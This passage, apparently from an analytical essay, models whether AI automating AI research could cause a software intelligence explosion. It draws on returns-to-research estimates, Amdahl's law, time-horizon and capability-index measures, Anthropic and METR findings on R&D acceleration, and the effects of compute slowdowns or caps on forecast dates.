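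He also gives a reason why estimates of r may be too high. Some innovations save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. Measured efficiency therefore rose as labs scaled up their training runs, even without new ideas. If half of past software growth came from scaling, research effort produced only the other half, and the true r is half the measured one. Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he had thought, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%.

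Training efficiency may also be the wrong thing to measure, since the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on how much compute each one needs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore gives most weight to the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance. It combines an estimate of how fast that requirement is falling with three estimates of training efficiency, which gives a growth rate for efficiency of 0.92, or 2.5-fold a year. Dividing this by a growth rate of 0.86 for lab staff gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The paper deliberately leaves experimental compute out of its model. Dividing instead by 1.15, the growth rate of OpenAI's research effort, would give an r of 0.8. In the paper's simulations, uncertainty about the growth of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty over whether an intelligence explosion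 occurs, more than all the other inputs together.

### Inputs that the data miss

OpenAI's researchers also use ideas from universities and other labs, which its staff and compute figures don't include. Research outside the labs has probably grown more slowly, so leaving it out makes the estimated growth in effort too high and r too low. Suppose half of the effort behind OpenAI's software came from outside and grew half as fast as its own. Total effort would then have grown at 0.86 instead of 1.15, and r would be about 1.3.

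Paper counts have a similar problem. Transformers rely on "residual connections", an idea inspired by work in computer vision, so a count of papers on language misses some of the research behind language models. But adding every paper on vision would include a lot of unrelated work. The direction of the error depends on whether the missing fields grew faster or slower than the ones counted. Paper counts also largely miss the many people in AI labs who train models and publish nothing.

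The equation itself would remain in doubt even with better data. Economists have tested it on inputs and outputs that grow by a few per cent a year, but a software intelligence explosion would involve growth of several orders of magnitude. The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, some discoveries have to follow others, and experiments take time to run. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which extra research effort achieves less and less when that effort is large relative to the current software level. This version avoids the absurd result, but Ho and Whitfill note that its parameters are even harder to estimate.

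## More researchers, better researchers and the share of tasks automated

The estimates so far treat research labour, L, as a single quantity. The equations account for differences in researchers' ability only by counting a better researcher as several ordinary ones.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, objects that more researchers can't always replace better ones. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If a first-year computer science student does a thousandth as much research as Radford, the standard equation treats a thousand students as his equal. However small the fraction, the equation implies that enough students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Enough students could write any amount of routine code, but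 they might never come up with a new kind of model.

Forecasts based on the number of copies of an AI system face the same objection. The estimate that OpenAI's chips could supply 20 million researcher-days a day assumes that each copy is as good as an expert. If the copies can write code but can't judge which experiments are worth running, another million copies will produce more code, but people will still have to choose the experiments. A forecast therefore has to account for which research tasks AI can do, as well as how many copies a lab can run.

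### The speed limit when people do the rest

Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours, and AI systems take over tasks that used to fill 90 of them. If people do the remaining tasks at the same speed as before, the project still takes at least 10 hours, so AI can make it at most ten times faster. When AI takes over a fraction f of the work, measured by the hours it used to take, the limit is

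maximum speed-up = 1/(1 − f)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it. The limit is 2 if f is 0.5, 10 if f is 0.9 and 100 if f is 0.99. AI reaches the limit only if it does its tasks instantly. If it works k times as fast as people, and the tasks must be done one after another, the speed-up is 1/(1 − f + f/k).

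| Fraction automated, f | AI 10 times as fast as people | AI 100 times as fast | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Increasing the share of tasks automated from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the limit tenfold, as much as going from 0 to 0.9 does. The last few tasks therefore matter far more than their share of hours suggests, and they need not be the most intellectually demanding. According to The Decoder, human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

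By the same arithmetic, research could speed up a great deal while people still do some of it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing this possibility.

The limit applies to research labour, and research effort rises by less because it also needs experiments. With a Cobb-Douglas function, fixed experimental compute and the labour share of 0.34 from Anthropic's spending, effort could rise at most 1.3-fold at f = 0.5, 2.2-fold at 0.9 and 4.8-fold at 0.99. To double research effort, AI would have to take over about 87% of the work.

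On the other hand, Amdahl's law may underestimate how much AI can speed up research. AI can help people with the tasks it can't take over, and if this help doubles their speed, the maximum speedup doubles too. The formula also assumes that tasks are needed in fixed proportions, so doing more of the automated tasks can't make up for doing less of the others. In practice, a lab might run a hundred quick automated checks on an idea and spend less time thinking about it beforehand.

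### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli builds a model that allows some of this flexibility. It divides AI research into many necessary tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks, f, that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. The supply of AI labour, X, is efficiency multiplied by the compute that runs AI researchers, and is measured in human-researcher equivalents.

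The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ between 0 and 1. In this model σ describes how far extra work on one task makes up for less work on another. If H is the number of human researchers, their combined labour with AI is

L = [f^(1/σ) × X^ρ + (1 − f)^(1/σ) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This is a CES function whose weights depend on f. It applies when f is below X/(H + X). Above that point, there isn't enough AI labour for all the tasks AI can do, so people do some of them, and L equals H + X.

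If AI labour is unlimited, the first term vanishes and L approaches

L_max = H / (1 − f)^(1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's limit. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is much higher, as the next table shows. The figures are multiples of what the human researchers could do alone.

| Fraction automated, f | AI labour 10 times human labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited | Unlimited, σ = 0 |
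|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 207 | 367 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 11 | 959 | 134,000 | 100 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a hundred times more AI labour raises total research labour only from 4.3 to 5.8, because people still have to do the other half. Raising the share of tasks automated, f, from 0.9 to 0.99 does not increase the total if AI labour is just ten times human labour, because the lab has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Both AI labour and f have to rise for research labour to keep growing.

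An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware therefore has to meet two conditions. Each doubling of cumulative research effort has to more than double efficiency, and it also has to more than double the human limit, L_max. In terms of growth rates,

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research labour > 1

capability return = shrinkage of the human-only share / [(1 − σ) × growth of research labour] > 1

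The efficiency return is the return to research, r, with the software level measured by how efficiently AI runs. The capability return has no counterpart in the earlier estimates, which mostly assumed that AI already did all the research labour. In Tadepalli's model, the human-only share keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it, and an explosion can occur if the share shrinks fast enough.

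### Estimating the two returns

Measuring capability is difficult because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli avoids this problem by using METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes half the time. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. The human-only share is then the share of research hours spent on longer tasks.

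METR's time horizon for the leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. About 46% of this growth comes from better software and the rest from more training compute, so the rate on fixed hardware would be 0.89. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. On fixed hardware, the human-only share would then shrink at a rate of 1.16 a year. If people did half the work today, they would do about 16% after one year and 5% after two.

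The growth rate of the human limit is 1.16 divided by 0.39, the value of 1 − σ. Dividing that rate by 0.86, the growth rate of lab staff, gives the capability return, which is 3.45 when calculated from unrounded figures, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency return, the r of 1.07 from the previous section, is much closer to the threshold.

The capability estimate is less certain than its distance from 1 suggests. The 60% figure depends on how many research hours go to very long tasks, and Tadepalli fitted it to just 15 tasks, which took people more than four hours but no more than 18.5. Either fitting to all tasks longer than one hour or setting σ to 0, as in Amdahl's law, lowers the capability return to about 1.4. Making both changes lowers it to about 0.5.

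Task length is also a doubtful measure of difficulty. AI may well learn to do weeks of dataset cleaning before it learns to choose a research direction, which may take a person only an afternoon. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work because they are scored automatically, have a clear scope and need little outside context. If the tasks that AI finds hardest are short but depend on context, a growing time horizon will overstate how fast the human-only share shrinks.

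Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, only the capability return did, so AI could do enough tasks but didn't become cheap enough to run. Only the efficiency return exceeded 1 in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. He says the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are based on published evidence that is sparse and noisy. The share of simulations with an explosion rises from 0% in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

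Three of the four estimates of efficiency growth that he combines lie between 0.92 and 1.17 a year, but the fourth is only 0.09 because it includes only improvements that help equally at every scale of training. Using the fourth alone would put the efficiency return at about 0.1, and no explosion could then occur, whatever tasks AI learned to do.

Even the 49% applies only if experimental compute is never scarce, because the model leaves it out. If research effort is a Cobb-Douglas function of labour and a fixed stock of experimental compute, both returns would have to exceed 1/s, where s is the labour share, instead of 1. If s is 0.34, the threshold is 2.9, which is above 2.52, the top of the 95% interval for the efficiency return.

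The model may also be too conservative, because it gives no extra weight to AI doing a task better than any person. Within each task, Tadepalli treats quality and cost as interchangeable, so an AI system with outstanding judgement counts the same as a cheap one with adequate judgement. He acknowledges that this brings back the problem of Radford and the students, but finds it easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. This is fairly convincing for writing code but less so for choosing what to work on, and he notes that his model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute more efficiently than their best experts suggests that such gains have already begun.

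### What one more point of capability is worth

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to list tasks. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and ask how much research effort rises when a lab's best model gains one point. In their model, progress on fixed hardware accelerates if

r × (rise in research effort per point) × (points gained from better software) > 1

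They set r to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. For the last term they use 6.5, the slope of the index against the logarithm of training compute. This assumes better software raises the index exactly as more training compute does. The rise in research effort per point must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Each doubling of the software level adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, 4.5 points roughly double it. With r equal to 1, doubling the effort is just enough for the next doubling of software to take as long as the last one. If each point adds less than 15%, progress slows down.

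One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To see how close labs are to the 15% threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, a 2026 model that scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers, surveyed for the launch of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

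The fourfold figure is weak evidence, because staff estimated it themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the results were of little use in judging the overall risk. It objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

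A fourfold gain in people's productivity also raises research effort less than fourfold, because experiments don't speed up with the people. With a labour share of 0.34, research effort would rise only 1.6-fold over the 16 points, or about 3% a point. Estimates of this conversion differ widely. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that overall AI progress would double if people worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. If the relationship is a simple power law, the exponent on labour is 0.43 on Redwood's guess and 0.19 on Anthropic's estimate, so a fourfold productivity gain would speed up progress 1.8-fold or 1.3-fold, respectively.

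But the gap between 9% and 15% depends on r, which is also uncertain. If r were above about 1.8, 9% a point would be enough. Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, 1.89, is just above that level, though it leaves out the contribution of compute. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising. They point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The gain from the latest point could therefore be much larger than the average over 16 points.

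### How much a lab would have to spend on AI researchers

Cunningham and colleagues give a second way to estimate the gain per point, which uses a lab's budget instead of a survey. They assume that the supply of AI labour is

AI labour = (compute that runs AI researchers) × e^(γ × index)

The parameter γ is the proportional gain in AI labour from one more point on the index. They put it between roughly 0.15 and 0.3, so one point is worth about 15–30% more AI researchers. If the lab minimises its costs, the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI labour equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, which gives

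rise in research effort per point = γ × (share of spending on running AI researchers)

The left side must be at least 0.15. If γ is 0.3, the share must be at least 0.15/0.3, or about half of all research spending. If γ is 0.15, the share must be the entire budget, which leaves nothing for people or experiments.

Half would be a very large share to spend on running AI researchers. Anthropic's staff accounted for about 34% of the combined cost of staff and research compute in the first half of 2026. If that stayed the same and AI researchers took 50%, only 16% would remain for experiments and training runs. No lab has published the share it currently spends on AI researchers.

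This requirement comes from several assumptions, and changing them can move it a long way:

- **The return to research is 1.** If r is 2, the share has to reach only about 26% with γ at 0.3, or 51% with γ at 0.15.
- **The estimate of γ still holds.** It comes from dividing the results of two separate studies, which used different tasks and different generations of models, and Cunningham and colleagues say that it is out of date.
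- **Capability helps only by adding AI labour.** If a better model also chooses more informative experiments, each point is worth more than the formula suggests and the required share falls.
- **The lab spends its money well.** A lab that has only just begun to use AI researchers may be spending much less on them than they are worth.

The formula for AI labour also has the flaw that Tadepalli's example shows. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so with γ between 0.15 and 0.3, the formula implies that 11 to 120 copies of the older model could replace one copy of the newer one. That may be true for simple coding, but no number of copies would be enough for a task that the older model always gets wrong. One more point on the index could therefore be worth far more than 30% if it let AI take over a task that was holding up everything else, and far less if it only made AI better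 at tasks it already did well.

### How much of AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, comes closest to measuring the share of work automated inside a lab. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic divided the work into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it.

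The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. One level below, it "collaborates" by doing large portions of the task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at these two levels, and none was fully autonomous.

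The limit in Amdahl's law depends on f, the fraction of work that no longer takes any of people's time. None of these percentages measures f, and the limit varies widely with which one is used in its place. If only fully autonomous work counts, f is zero and AI has not yet removed any tasks. If all the work that Claude leads counts, f is 0.26 and the limit is a 1.35-fold speed-up. If everything at the top two levels counts, f is above 0.9 and the limit is more than tenfold. The true value of f depends on how many hours people spend supervising, directing and correcting Claude, which the ratings don't measure.

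The weights are another difficulty, because the formula needs the hours that each task took before automation. If a lab weights tasks by current staff time, each task that AI takes over loses weight, and the measured share understates how much of the original work AI has taken over. AI also creates new work. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI relatively useless as a measure, because having AI changes what a company chooses to do. Suppose a team had 100 hours of work, and AI took over 20 of them and also did extra tests and charts that would once have taken 80 hours. AI would now be doing 56% of the work, but f would be 0.2, and the original project could go at most 1.25 times faster.

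Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method for measuring this share and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. Measurement errors probably don't explain all of the rise from below 1% to 26% in six months. The rise shows that AI is taking on more of each task, but not how much human time the tasks still take.

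Testing AI on a whole research problem would not measure f. Suppose a model tried to invent a training method as good as one people had developed, and its method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. That score would measure the quality of the result, not the share of the research that AI had done. A model might do nearly all the project's coding and testing and still score close to zero because it failed to produce the right idea.

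If AI did fail in this way, people would still have to do at least one important task, inventing the method. How much this would limit a lab depends on the share of researchers' time the task takes. If it takes 1% and AI does everything else, research labour can increase by a factor of up to 100, compared with about 3.3 if it takes 30%.

Research also involves many smaller decisions about what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's choice was at least as good as the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. Such decisions take up few hours, so automating them would hardly change f, which is based on hours, even though a lab that made them better would waste fewer experiments.

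Measuring the overall speed of progress doesn't reveal f either. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on an investigation inside Anthropic. Its main finding, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative,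 because Anthropic redacted it.

Very different values of f could explain the same acceleration. AI might have taken over half of the research labour while people did the rest at their old speed, or it might have made people twice as fast at everything without taking over any task completely. Labour would have doubled in both cases. Doubling it again would require AI to take over half of the remaining tasks in the first case, but only a better assistant in the second. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly helped them and made few fully autonomous contributions, which is closer to the second case.

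Records of how researchers spend their time would distinguish between the two. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track researchers' time, along with the capital share of research spending, because existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and provide little evidence about how labs choose ideas. A lab could record the hours that people spend choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and repeat the exercise as its models improve. If a type of project that once took people 100 hours now took 25, with equally good results, the hours for each stage would show whether AI had removed some tasks or shortened them all.

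## How far extra research labour moves a forecast date

Doubling a lab's research labour shortens the wait for its next milestone by less than half, because experiments account for part of research effort, ideas get harder to find as software improves, and some of the progress comes from training compute, which extra researchers do not increase. The basic model of AI research combines these effects in a short formula for the number of years saved.

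### A one-off rise in labour

Suppose a lab's software has been improving at a steady rate. The Jones equation gives that rate as R^λ / A^β, so research effort has been growing just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. Labour then suddenly rises m-fold and goes on growing at its old rate. With a Cobb-Douglas function, research effort jumps by a factor of m^s and stays higher by that factor than it would otherwise have been.

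Software improves faster for a while, but the faster it improves, the sooner the easy ideas run out. Growth returns to its old rate once A^β has gained as much from the change as R^λ did:

β × (gain in ln A) = λ × s × ln m

Since r = λ/β, the software level ends up higher by

gain in ln A = r × s × ln m

The logarithm of effective compute rises each year by g_A + g_T, the growth rates of software and training compute. If the milestone is a fixed amount of effective compute, the lab therefore reaches it early by

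years saved = r × s × ln m / (g_A + g_T)

Suppose r is 1 and software improves threefold a year, so g_A is 1.10. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and 4.5-fold growth gives a g_T of 1.50. A tenfold rise in labour then brings the forecast date forward by 0.27 years (about three months) if s is 0.3, and by 0.62 years (about seven months) if s is 0.7.

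These savings are much smaller than in the earlier example, where tenfold labour cut a ten-year wait to 5.6 years. In that example research effort would otherwise have stayed constant. Here labour was already tripling every year, so the lab would have had ten times as much about two years later anyway.

Because the formula contains a logarithm, a thousandfold increase in labour saves only three times as much time as a tenfold increase. The thousandfold increase saves 0.8 years if s is 0.3 and 1.9 years if s is 0.7. To save one year, a lab would need about 5,900 times as much labour if s is 0.3, or 41 times as much if s is 0.7.

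If σ is below 1, extra labour can save only a limited amount of time. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, research effort can rise at most 32-fold, so even unlimited labour would bring the milestone forward by only 16 months.

The gain also arrives gradually. The lab gets at least three quarters of it in the first year if λ and β are both 1, but only about half if both are 0.5. The formula therefore overstates how far the date of an already close milestone moves.

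### Labour that keeps growing

A one-off rise in research labour brings a milestone forward by the same amount of time whether it is five years away or twenty, but a lasting rise in labour's growth rate has a larger effect on more distant milestones. If labour's growth rate rises by δ, software's growth rate eventually rises by r × s × δ. With s = 0.3, one extra doubling of labour a year (δ = 0.69) shortens a five-year forecast by about four months and a ten-year forecast by about eight.

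Neither case describes AI researchers very well, because better software lets the same chips supply more of their labour. Suppose labour keeps tripling every year as chips and staff increase, and also rises in proportion to the software level. If experimental compute triples too, software growth settles where

g_A = r × [s × (g_A + 1.10) + (1 − s) × 1.10]

which gives g_A = 1.10 × r / (1 − r × s). With r at 1, software eventually improves 4.8-fold a year if s is 0.3 and 39-fold a year if s is 0.7.

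The next table gives the months saved on a five-year forecast when λ and β both equal 1, allowing for the delay before gains arrive.

| Change in research labour | s = 0.3 | s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold rise, once | 3 months | 7 months |
| One extra doubling every year | 4 months | 8 months |
| Labour rises in proportion to software | 7 months | 21 months |
| Tenfold rise, then in proportion to software | 11 months | 33 months |

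The choice of labour share moves the date by only about four months in the first two rows, but by nearly two years in the last. If r × s were above 1, as with r = 2 and s = 0.7, software growth would keep accelerating until something limited it, and the date would depend mostly on that limit. The last two rows assume that AI can do all the research labour from the first day. If only people could do some of the tasks, the date would come forward by less.

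### Newer growth rates

Changing the growth rate of software in the formula also changes r, because most people estimate r as g_A / g_R, where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Substituting this for r gives

years saved = (s × ln m / g_R) × g_A / (g_A + g_T)

The term in brackets is the number of years research effort would normally take to grow by as much as the extra labour raises it. If effort triples every year, a tenfold rise in labour equals 0.63 years of growth when s = 0.3 and 1.47 years when s = 0.7. The remaining term is software's share of the growth in effective compute. It is 42% in the example above and can't exceed 100% unless training compute shrinks, so the lab could save at most 0.63 years in the first case and 1.47 years in the second.

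If software progress is tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, software's share rises to 60%, and a tenfold rise in labour brings the forecast date forward by 0.38 or 0.89 years. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the state of the leading labs, similarly puts software's share of overall AI progress at perhaps 60% or 80%. It estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 or 1.2.

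Some estimates of software growth are much higher, but they measure progress in reproducing existing capabilities. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the least training compute used to reach a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A developer can achieve such reductions by training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's review of software progress points out that this lowers the compute needed for existing capabilities but does not help a developer go beyond the larger model. The lower estimates are therefore a better basis for forecasting a new milestone.

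Progress has also sped up in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. In this case the text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Without knowing how much compute each model used, we cannot tell how much of this faster fall came from better software.

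METR's investigation of Anthropic is easier to use, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration it found. If capabilities are growing 1.9 times as fast as before, and Anthropic's earlier growth matched the figures used here, effective compute now grows at 4.9 a year instead of 2.6. With r still at 1, a tenfold rise in labour would bring the forecast date forward by only about two months if s = 0.3 and four months if s = 0.7, because the lab now makes the same progress in about half the time.

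In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two, which puts the company about a year ahead of its old trend. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR estimates, it has saved Anthropic roughly ten months.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has good reason to buy them more chips, and those chips speed up research too. The paper uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the growth in research compute included, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, or less than six months of the year saved.

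His argument also affects forecasts, because experimental compute may not stay on its old path when labour rises. If enough chips were available, a lab could match a tenfold rise in labour with a tenfold rise in experimental compute. Its research effort would then rise tenfold instead of by a factor of 10^s, and it would reach the milestone almost 11 months early, whatever the labour share.

### When gains appear only at large scale

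The formula treats software and training compute as separate, so better software multiplies the value of any amount of compute by the same factor. Hans Gundlach and colleagues dispute this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). In their experiments, mentioned earlier, the Transformer's advantage over an older design grew with the size of the run. Extrapolating to runs of 10^23 operations, they estimated that modern methods are more than 20,000 times as efficient as the LSTM, the main design for language models before the Transformer.

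Most of that gain came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Everything else they examined contributed little. They concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than people had assumed.

The headline figure is an extrapolation to runs 100,000 times larger than any in the experiments, the largest of which used about 10^18 operations. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17. The figure also relies on earlier studies for the effect of better data and leaves out post-training. But the basic claim doesn't depend on the exact figure, because the gap between the two designs was already widening in the experiments.

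Such scale-dependence lowers the estimate of r. If half of past growth in A came from larger training runs, the estimate halves, and a tenfold rise in labour brings the forecast date forward by only about 1.6 months with s = 0.3 and 3.7 months with s = 0.7.

Slower growth in training compute would delay a milestone more if some software progress came from scaling. If compute growth fell from 4.5-fold to twofold a year while research effort kept growing as before, a milestone five years away would take 7.3 years if software progress were independent of scale, and 8.7 years if half of it came from scaling.

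In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that these effects inflate estimates of r but expects the error to be small. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a lab trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The lab calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so it concludes that its software became 3.3 times as efficient.

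To remove the effect of scale, the lab should instead run its 2026 methods with 2025's compute and estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match the result. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25, the true gain is 2.5-fold. The difference is modest because training compute only tripled between the two models. Both sets of methods are presumably also based on Transformers, so both benefit from whatever Transformers gain from scale. Scale would account for much more of the gain if the lab compared its latest model with methods from ten years earlier.

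This reply is convincing if labs do measure progress that way, which Davidson says is a guess. But even in his example, the logarithmic growth rate of software falls by about a quarter, which would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9. An error of that size hardly matters for a forecast of a few years, but it could change the answer to whether progress accelerates on fixed hardware.

Large runs may also be needed to discover algorithmic improvements in the first place. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from XLab at the University of Chicago reports that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. In that case, a lab short of chips would miss some improvements and benefit less from those it had. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is more cautious. It treats scale-dependence as only weak evidence against extrapolating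 from past software progress, and as part of a plausible case either for or against a software intelligence explosion.

### A slowdown in compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, measures AI capability by METR's time horizon. In its main model, training compute raises capability directly, and experimental compute is the only input to software research.

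On a steady path, software grows at r times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth of compute (in logarithms) also halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested the model's assumption that better methods help equally at every scale, using two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods are nearly the same and only the amount of training differs. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line, with a similar slope for both families. Doubling training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37%. The similar slopes suggest that the assumption holds, contrary to Gundlach and colleagues. But this is weak evidence, because both families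 are modern Transformers from the same period, so comparing them could not reveal a change like the one from LSTMs to Transformers. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker do not regard the test as decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute up to 2030, as reported by The Information. In this projection, compute keeps growing at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. AI systems would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend predicts. They would reach an 80% success rate on such tasks seven years later than the trend predicts. The 80% milestone is delayed more because more of the progress it requires comes after the slowdown begins.

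If extra training compute has diminishing returns, the delays are longer. The test on the two families showed some sign of this, and allowing for it lengthened the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

The model's forecast dates already look too late. Its baseline assumes that AI time horizons double every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025, but those of the leading AI systems have doubled about every four months since 2023. The projected delays are more useful than the dates, but they depend on the model leaving out labour as an input to research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker say the model holds only until a software intelligence explosion begins, if one does.

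In an appendix, they add human researchers with a Cobb-Douglas function. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They set labour's share at 0.67, citing an estimate for OpenAI, but in that estimate two thirds was compute's share. With one third for labour, the reduction would be closer to 50%. They also point out that investment pays for both staff and chips, so a fall in investment would probably slow growth in both.

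The labour share has a much larger effect on whether AI researchers could make up for such a slowdown. Return to the five-year milestone and the earlier growth rates, with r at 1, and suppose that the growth rates of training and experimental compute both halve while labour keeps tripling every year. Ignoring the delay before gains arrive, the results are as follows:

| Labour share s | Time to the milestone | One-off rise in labour that would restore the five-year date |
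|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | No amount is enough |
| 0.3 | 8.9 years | About 170 million times |
| 0.7 | 7.7 years | About 700 times |

A lab might achieve a 700-fold rise in labour by automating its research, but not a 170-million-fold rise. If labour and compute are complements, it is possible that no amount of labour would be enough, even with s = 0.7. With a labour share close to those implied by the labs' spending, a lasting slowdown in compute would therefore delay milestones by years, and a single jump in AI labour would recover only part of the delay.

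A similar calculation applies to deliberate limits on compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies move chips from improving capabilities to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The share is 64% in their example of a company's accounts, so the cap would reduce it by a factor of 4.3. If training and experimental compute both fell by that factor and labour stayed the same, the formula with s = 0.3 would also give a delay of about a year. If AI did all the research labour and the chips running it were also cut, the delay would be about 13 months.

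### Progress without much more training compute

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities at his company. He adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates of training compute have typically been too high. Yet he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

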